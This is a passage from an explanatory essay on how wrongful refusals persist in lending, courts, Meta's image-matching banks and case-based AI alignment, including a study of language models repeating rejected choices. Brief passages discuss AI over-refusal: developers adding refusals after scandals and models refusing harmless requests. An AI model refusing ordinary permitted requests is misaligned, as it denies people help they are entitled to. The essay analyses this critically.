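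In the lending simulation, four algorithms that used only approved applicants' outcomes left gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points between the groups' approval rates for creditworthy people. SELLF reduced the gap to 3 points but earned much less. Starting from 1,000 units of money, it had an average balance of 1,246 over the simulation, compared with about 1,625 for the other four. An algorithm that could see every outcome had a gap of 5 points and a balance of 1,157, so most of the lost profit seems to come from making approvals fairer rather than from missing data.

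A variant that refused the least promising applicants outright and randomised only among the rest had a gap of 5 points and a balance of 1,326. But in a simulated school-admissions task, no algorithm met the fairness target, including the one that was given every outcome. The target in that task was to make the groups equally likely to pass an exam, and admissions decisions could only partly influence exam results.

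### Objections to exploration

The strongest objection is that exploration puts people at risk so that an institution can learn. A borrower who defaults on an experimental loan damages their credit record, and bail experiments endanger people who never agreed to take part. In New York, 4.8% of the released defendants in the riskiest 1% were rearrested for murder, rape or robbery. If detained defendants behaved the same way, releasing 1,000 of them would lead to about 48 such arrests. Kilbertus and colleagues call it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip, and say that using chance in criminal justice decisions needs a wider ethical debate.

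Some settings rule out exploration. A court can't release a murder defendant for research where the law requires detention, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* acknowledges that deploying a policy for learning may be infeasible in highly consequential settings. Valdrighi and colleagues leave the social cost of gathering data with worse models to future work.

Exploration is also inefficient when failures are rare and severe. After n trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that an action causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 trials, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without one. If the true rate were one in 1,000, running all 30,000 trials would cause about 30 disasters, though the developer would presumably stop after the first.

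But refusing to experiment also harms people. A court that never tests its detention rule may jail the same kind of harmless defendant for decades, and those defendants didn't agree to this either. Which harm is greater depends on how bad each error is and how many future cases a better rule would affect, as in Wei's formula.

### Cheaper and safer trials

A lender can limit its trial loans to applicants just below the threshold. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) set a floor below the threshold, approve a random share of the people in between, and refuse everyone under the floor. The algorithm adjusts both the floor and the threshold as results arrive. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default loses $700, a trial loan to someone with a 65% chance of repaying loses $50 on average, while one to someone with a 30% chance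 loses $400. Trials near the threshold are also the most likely to change a decision.

Yang and colleagues prove that a lender with no exploration overestimates the typical credit scores of both good and bad borrowers, because it sees only people with high scores. It can then set the threshold too high. Their method corrects the error if the scores in each group have a single peak and the lender needs to learn only one unknown number, such as the median. If those assumptions are wrong, lending to people just below the threshold may reveal little about those further down. A group that the model predicts will repay 30% of its loans, but that would repay 80%, might never come above the floor.

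Smaller commitments limit the damage from each trial. A bank can lend a tenth of the usual amount, or an employer can offer an internship before a permanent job. Yang and colleagues find that such intermediate steps correct the data more slowly than full trials but can cost less overall. The results are harder to interpret, because someone might repay a small loan and default on a large one. Suppose 90% of borrowers repay the small loan, including half of those who would default on the large one. Then 80% would repay the large one. A lender that doesn't know what share of those defaulters repay the small loan can conclude only that at most 90% of borrowers would repay the large one, assuming that everyone who would repay a large loan also repays a small one.

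Instead of using a lottery to explore, a lender could approve every nth applicant it would otherwise refuse, as Kilbertus and colleagues point out. This makes the process easier to audit, although an applicant refused because of their place in the order may find it as arbitrary as a lottery.

An institution can also avoid trials by comparing decision-makers who already differ in leniency, as researchers did with New York's judges. Chen and colleagues show that when one decision-maker is the most lenient with every kind of case, that person's record gives the highest, and so most informative, lower bound on the chance of an outcome. A lender that replaces twenty loan officers with one model loses this evidence because the model applies the same cut-off to everyone.

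## How early refusals become precedents that are hard to reverse

In a retraining loop, a wrong refusal lasts because refused cases produce no outcomes. A wrong refusal can also last despite plenty of evidence against it if people or systems treat it as a precedent, a reason to refuse the next similar case. In 2022, for example, Meta left a political cartoon on a list of banned images although its own reviewers had accepted 210 appeals from people whose copies it had removed.

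### What a precedent has that a data point lacks

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), following an old dictionary, defines a precedent as a previous case that people may take as an example or a rule for later ones. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the doctrine of stare decisis also gives precedents authority, so a judge must sometimes follow an earlier decision that the judge thinks is wrong. Lower courts must follow the decisions of higher ones, and some courts must follow their own past decisions. The reasons judges give help later courts work out which facts mattered.

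A court can avoid following a precedent in two ways. It can distinguish the new case, accepting the earlier decision but limiting its scope because the cases differ in a relevant way. If it has enough authority, it can also overrule the decision and replace it with a new rule. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, call distinguishing the more typical of the two.

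Unlike a court ruling, a data point has no authority of its own. Suppose forty county courts reject a certain kind of claim, and then the Supreme Court allows one. Every later court will follow the Supreme Court, but a model trained on all 41 results with equal weight will learn that such claims fail 98% of the time.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) shows what else a record needs, using an example of two companies that sued over stolen trade secrets. The first company won, even though it had told outsiders its secret. The second lost, even though the defendant had obtained its secret by deception. Both companies had taken the same security measures, and in both cases a competitor could have worked out the secret by studying the product.

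A third company now sues, and all four facts apply. Its case is at least as strong as the first company's, because the defendant also used deception, so it should win. But its case is no stronger than the second company's, because the third company had told outsiders the secret, so it should lose. The facts and results of the earlier cases can't settle the matter alone. Common-law courts would also ask which court made each decision, when, and whether a later court overruled it. If the second ruling was more recent and came from a higher court, the third company should lose. If it came from a county court, it isn't binding. Di Florio and colleagues build a formal logic that adds this information about past decisions to a classifier, though they have not tested it on real cases.

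The table compares a court judgment with three ways AI systems store past decisions. Retrieved cases are earlier decisions that a system looks up and adds to a model's prompt.

| Form of the past decision | Authority | Reasons | How to narrow it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Binds lower courts | In the written opinion | Distinguish the new case | Overrule it |
| Training example | Depends on the number of similar examples | Lost unless the example includes them | Add contrasting examples | Change the label and retrain |
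| Retrieved case | Depends on the model and its instructions | Available if someone stored them | Have the model look for differences | Delete or mark the case |
| Entry on a banned list | Absolute for anything that matches | Often none | Impossible without a new rule | Delete the entry |

An entry on a banned list may stay there until somebody decides to check the list, even though it is technically the easiest kind of precedent to reverse, since one deletion is enough. A court, by contrast, has an occasion to reconsider a rule whenever someone challenges it.

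### Which disputes reach a judge

Courts publish judgments only in disputes that the parties fail to settle. Priest and Klein (1982), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, modelled how this affects the law. They assumed that both sides know the legal standard but estimate the facts with some error, and that they settle whenever both would prefer some settlement to a trial. A dispute then goes to trial if

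P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, S is what settling would cost them, and J is the sum at stake.

Suppose the judgment, J, would be $100,000, a trial would cost $30,000 and settling would cost $10,000. The parties will go to trial if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) shows why that happens mostly in close cases. If the plaintiff thinks the facts fall exactly on the legal line, and the defendant's estimate of the facts is one standard deviation lower, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees 16%. They go to trial because the gap is 34 points. If the plaintiff's case is much weaker and they disagree about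 the facts by the same amount, their estimates might be 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

A collection of judgments can be misleading about ordinary disputes. Suppose 1,000 creditors have signed contracts. The debtors pay 950 of them without a trial because they would certainly lose. In the other 50 disputes, the signature may be forged, and the creditors win 25. A model trained on the judgments would predict that a creditor with a signed contract wins half the time, although 975 of the 1,000 would win if every dispute went to trial.

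Priest and Klein's best-known prediction was that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials if both sides had the same amount at stake. Klerman and Lee find that most other models of litigation don't support this prediction, and that the evidence for it is modest. The assumption that parties settle whenever they can is also doubtful, since bargaining may fail when one side knows something the other doesn't. But nearly all the models and a large body of evidence support the more basic claim that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes. Klerman and Lee also reject Priest and Klein's view that we can't learn anything about the law from win rates, so a biased collection of judgments can still be informative.

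The model also predicts that when defendants have more at stake than plaintiffs, plaintiffs will win fewer than half of trials, and tests have partly confirmed this. A lender facing hundreds of similar complaints may care far more about the first ruling than the customer in that case does. The lender can pay customers with strong cases to settle and let a weak case go to judgment, so the first precedent may favour the lender even if most of the complaints are justified.

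### Rules drawn from an unusual case

A court can decide an unusual case correctly and still draw a bad rule from it. Suppose the first florist to ask a lender for a loan has forged accounts. The lender is right to refuse, but if it then refuses all florists, it will turn away many honest ones.

Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that when judges make a rule while deciding a case, they are prone to assume that future cases will resemble it. A rule covers many future cases, so a judge has to estimate what those cases will be like. People tend to overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone buying insurance a week after a hurricane, for instance, may overestimate the chance of another. A vivid dispute may distort a judge's estimate in the same way. Schauer adds that the incentives to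 litigate may make the cases that reach court especially unrepresentative of the others a rule will cover.

The argument matters only if what a court announces affects later decisions. As evidence that it does, Schauer notes that all 222 briefs filed in the US Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004 quoted at least one of the court's earlier decisions. Schauer doesn't claim that the problem settles whether common law is worse than legislation. A typical case causes no distortion, and there may be other reasons to let judges make rules.

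In a reply, *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin finds the warning about bias persuasive but suggests that Schauer may be too harsh on common law overall, at least in its more traditional form. A judge who has to compare a dispute with many earlier ones has more than one example to consider, which should help if the examples vary, but less so if they are all unusual in the same way.

Writing rules in advance doesn't remove the problem either. *The Trouble with Cases*, by Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser, argues that regulators often write general rules in response to notorious but atypical events. A chatbot developer who adds refusals after a scandal could make the same mistake. The developer can at least test the new rule on a random sample of ordinary requests before adopting it, which a judge usually can't do.

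### Whether later decisions improve a bad rule

The legal scholar Richard Posner suggested that common law tends towards efficient rules, roughly those that minimise the total cost of accidents, mistakes and precautions. If so, bad early precedents would matter less, because later judges would gradually correct them. Gennaioli and Shleifer tested this idea with a mathematical model in *The Evolution of Precedent*. They assumed that judges have personal biases and that changing a precedent takes effort or burdens them in some other way. A judge who only mildly dislikes a rule will therefore leave it alone.

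In the model, the law reaches efficient rules only under very special circumstances, but it can improve on average under more plausible ones. The result depends on how judges change precedents. Gennaioli and Shleifer found that overruling makes the law unstable, because judges with opposing views can keep replacing each other's rules. Distinguishing a precedent can work better because it adds a relevant fact to the rule.

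At the invented bank, the officer refused 400 applicants with short credit histories, of whom 240 would have repaid. Suppose the bank then makes it a rule to refuse all such applicants. A later manager could overturn the rule and approve all 400, which would replace 240 wrong refusals with 160 bad loans. The manager after that could restore the rule.

Now suppose that 200 of the 400 have steady jobs, and 180 of those would repay. A manager who distinguishes these applicants and approves them makes 20 bad loans. The bank still wrongly refuses 60 of the other 200, so it makes 80 mistakes, fewer than under either simple rule. If the manager had instead chosen which 200 to approve using a fact unrelated to repayment, the bank would have made 80 bad loans and 120 wrong refusals, or 200 mistakes. Distinguishing applicants therefore reduces mistakes when the new fact helps predict repayment, but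 a biased decision-maker may choose a fact that doesn't.

The example also assumes the managers know who would have repaid. A real lender would have to approve some of the 400 to find out, whereas courts can sometimes learn that a rule is bad from the disputes it causes.

### The Colombian police cartoon

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps lists called Media Matching Service banks of images and videos its reviewers have already ruled on. Software turns each image into a string of data called a hash and looks for posts that match it. Depending on the bank, the system may delete a matching post, add a warning screen, or leave the post alone because reviewers have approved the image.

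The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes what happened after a reviewer put a harmless picture in the wrong image bank. The Board is an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground, above a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

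Meta removed the post 16 months later because it matched an entry in an image bank for criminal organisations. By then the post had only three views, and nobody had reported it. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal for a different reason, saying the post broke its rule against inciting violence. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

The system also removed other people's copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, yet the picture stayed in the bank. The successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the Colombian user lost the post, but a month later Meta still hadn't reviewed the entry. Meta reviewed it only after the Board took up the case, and then restored all the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on people's accounts.

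The success rate of appeals is usually a poor guide to how often moderators are wrong, but it is much better evidence here because every appeal concerned the same picture. If the cartoon had broken the rules and each review had an independent 10% chance of wrongly restoring it, the chance of the first five appeals all succeeding would have been one in 100,000. Meta could have discovered its mistake long before the 215th appeal.

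The Board overturned the original removal, although Meta had already restored the post. It also recommended that Meta reassess banked content when many appeals against its removal succeed, set time limits for taking harmless content out of the banks, and publish the banks' error rates for each policy. Meta must carry out the Board's decision about a post, but it may decline such recommendations. The public doesn't know how many copies of the cartoon Meta removed, because it barred the Board from publishing the number.

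### What consistency is worth

One of the main arguments for precedent is that identical posts get the same decision. Precedent also makes decisions more predictable and saves people from arguing the same point repeatedly. The Oversight Board's 2024 paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* illustrates this with sexual images made of people without their consent. Victims whose images are not in a bank of prohibited images may have to find and report every copy. Meta had banked a fake nude image resembling an American public figure, but it added one resembling an Indian public figure only after the Board asked about it.

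When a decision becomes a precedent, a single mistake can affect everyone. Suppose 100 people post the same harmless picture, and a reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly removing it. If reviewers judge every copy separately, about 10 people lose their posts. If the first decision applies to all the copies, the average is still 10, but there is a 90% chance that nobody loses a post and a 10% chance that all 100 people do.

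Reviewers can lower that average by taking more care over the first decision. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank. If each has a 10% chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful ban drops to 1%, and the average loss falls from 10 posts to one. But two reviewers can make the same mistake, and the cartoon entered the bank despite this safeguard. Precedent is therefore most useful when reviewers make the first decision carefully and can quickly reverse it in light of later evidence.

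### Case-based alignment

Some developers want AI systems to use precedents deliberately. In case-based alignment, people decide a set of sample cases, and these decisions guide a model's responses to new requests. A simple version would work as follows:

1. Collect requests for which the written rules give no clear answer.
2. Have people decide each one and record their reasons.
3. When a new request arrives, find the most similar decided cases and add them to the model's prompt.
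4. Instruct the model to follow those cases or explain why the new request is different.

Suppose the collection contains two earlier questions about igniting fireworks. People allowed an answer for a student calculating energy but refused one for someone who had threatened a neighbour. If a third person asks for help with a licensed stage show, the model can compare the request with both cases, even if no rule mentions stage shows.

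Caputo argues that judges and AI models have the same basic task. A judge extends patterns in past decisions to a new dispute, and a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. In both settings, several extensions may fit the past equally well, and judges choose among them by considering justice, policy or principle. Caputo thinks alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values, plays a similar role because it can make a model give a better answer than the one its training data make most likely.

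Ronald Dworkin held that judges should interpret past law in light of the principles that best justify it. Constitutional AI similarly uses written principles to train a model. Cass Sunstein emphasised reasoning by analogy and pointed out that people can agree about a case without agreeing on a theory that explains it. Case-based alignment relies on this kind of agreement. For example, two people might both refuse to help someone who threatened a neighbour, one because of the likely harm and the other because of the stated intention.

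Cases are also useful because nobody can write rules for every situation. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought rule-makers know too little about future facts and haven't fully settled their own aims. But cases alone don't determine what a model will learn. The 100 refused requests about killing people fit both a sensible rule and a rule against the word "kill".

A stronger objection is that the comparison leaves out authority. Judges may follow a precedent they disagree with because they have a duty to, whereas a training example only makes some responses more likely. Caputo regards precedent and training data as serving the same function in their fields, but the example of the forty county courts shows that one important decision can carry very different weight in each. Showing a model the relevant cases and telling it which are binding could reduce this difference.

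Case-based alignment could also repeat the courts' selection problem. If developers collect only disputed requests, the model has few ordinary ones to compare them with. Developers can fix this more easily than courts can, by adding a random sample of everyday requests and pairs of cases that differ in one important fact.

### When a model repeats a rejected choice

Case-based alignment assumes that a model will take account of the decisions in its prompt. Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, tested a simple version of that assumption. They had three open language models try to improve a software agent that operates phone screens. In each of 30 rounds, a model chose one of 40 possible changes, such as an edit to the agent's instructions. The system tested the change on 60 tasks and kept it if accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. The prompt for the next round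 listed earlier attempts, their results and whether the system had kept them.

The models seemed to avoid rejected changes in a preliminary test. Given lists of rejected changes, mostly chosen at random, they picked a listed change in only 5 of 180 trials. But during their own runs, they picked a change that the prompt showed as rejected in 329 of 924 choices, or 36%. Depending on the model, 28% to 63% of valid rounds repeated combinations that the system had already tested. These rounds were wasted because the system reused its stored results, so the outcome could not change.

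The preliminary test was easier because the models had little reason to choose most of the rejected changes. In a real run, the rejected changes were ones the model itself had identified as promising. When Chen and colleagues removed the history from 120 sampled prompts, the models chose those changes 51% of the time, compared with 30% when the history was included. Seeing the history therefore reduced repeats on average, but it made one of the three models, Mistral-Small-3.2, more likely to repeat a rejected change.

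The researchers then added a sentence to the same 120 prompts.

| Addition to the prompt | Choices that repeated a rejected change |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A list of the changes' codes, without explanation | About 25% |
| A statement that these changes were already in use or rejected | 9% |
| The same statement and an instruction not to propose them | 3% |

Most of the improvement came from stating clearly that the system had rejected the changes, even though the history already showed this. The explicit prohibition may have helped a little more, but this extra effect appeared almost entirely in Mistral and was too small to be certain.

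Recording a refusal therefore doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. The models also rarely reconsidered the earlier decisions openly. In a sample of 30 repeated choices, two automated raters found an explicit decision to try again in only two or three. The most common explanation was that the change would fix some failed task. By contrast, a court that departs from a precedent normally explains why the new case is different or the old decision was wrong.

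The study covers one artificial task and three mid-sized open models, so the rates may not apply to the best current systems. Comparing two related models suggests that extra reasoning helps. One reasoned at length before answering and repeated rejected changes in 2 of 40 situations, while the other answered directly and repeated them in 18.

A developer could prevent all repetition by deleting rejected options, an old technique in computer search. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and deletion can make a mistake permanent. Suppose the developer uses a noisy test that a useful change has a 30% chance of failing. Deleting every change that fails once would eliminate 30% of useful changes. Allowing a second attempt would reduce that to 9%.

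The filter also has to record what the rejection applied to. In this study, the system rejected a change for one version of the agent. Deleting that change from every future menu would also rule it out for other versions it might have helped.

### Ways to reverse a stored refusal

Recorded reasons can help a later reviewer see that a refusal no longer applies. If a lender notes that it refused someone because of an unpaid debt, a reviewer can check whether the person has since paid. Reasons can also reveal a weak decision. In the cartoon case, Meta kept the post down on appeal but changed its reason from criminal organisations to incitement, and that change might have prompted a closer look.

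The evidence that reasons help AI systems is mixed. Kim and Kim found that training language models on reasons without stock refusals made them less likely to refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues examined something closer to a stored reason, the examples of failed tasks listed beside each rejected change. Replacing these examples with irrelevant text of about the same length substantially changed how often one model repeated rejected choices, but had little effect on the other two models. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will use a reason just because it is in the prompt.

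Users can supply reasons too. On the Board's recommendation, Meta let people who appeal against hate speech removals explain what they meant. In February 2024 it received more than seven million such appeals, and eight in ten users chose to add this context. A third of those users said the post was a joke, and a fifth said it was meant to raise awareness. These figures don't measure whether the explanations made Meta's decisions more accurate.

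Appeals can correct a precedent only if a successful appeal triggers a review of the stored entry as well as restoring the post. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023) describes several tools for this. One is an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of the appeals succeed. Reviewers can then remove the entry and put harmless content in an "ignore" bank so that the system doesn't ban it again.

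The success rate matters because reviewers sometimes restore content by mistake. If they wrongly accept 10% of appeals, 215 appeals about a picture that breaks the rules would produce about 21 successes. A circuit breaker that counted only successes might release the picture. The cartoon's 98% success rate would have been easy to distinguish from 10%.

Meta said that some teams already had these tools and that it expected others to adopt them. For some banks, it also flags entries that attract many appeals within 48 hours for possible review. But it set no common deadline and declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that such figures would give an incomplete picture because later steps in the system can correct earlier errors. The cartoon case is good evidence that appeals can identify a bad entry, and that alerts don't help unless someone acts on them. Without published results,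 outsiders can't tell how well the newer tools work.

Scheduled re-review can find mistakes that nobody appeals. A platform might check a random sample of entries every month to estimate the error rate, and also check the entries that remove the most posts. Ideally, the people rechecking an entry wouldn't know the earlier decision, since they might simply repeat it. Meta says it regularly evaluates the accuracy of its banks and of the reviewers who add to them, but these checks usually cover one bank at a time, and it hasn't published the results.

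Expiry dates go further by ending a refusal unless someone renews it. Suppose a platform adds 1,000 entries a year to a bank and 2% of them are wrong. After ten years without corrections, 200 wrong entries are in force. If every entry expires after two years and reviewers catch all the mistakes at renewal, no more than about 40 wrong entries are in force at once. But the platform has to renew 980 correct entries from each year's batch, and any it forgets will let banned content return.

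The case for expiry dates rests more on this kind of reasoning than on evidence. The Board did not recommend them. Meta mentions set periods, varying by policy, for removing content from its banks, but doesn't describe entries that lapse automatically. A two-year limit would also have been far too slow for the cartoon, which had drawn hundreds of appeals by the time the Board intervened. Expiry is better suited to refusals that few people challenge, such as a lender's rule against a certain trade. Even after that rule expires, the lender will learn nothing new unless it approves some applicants from that trade.
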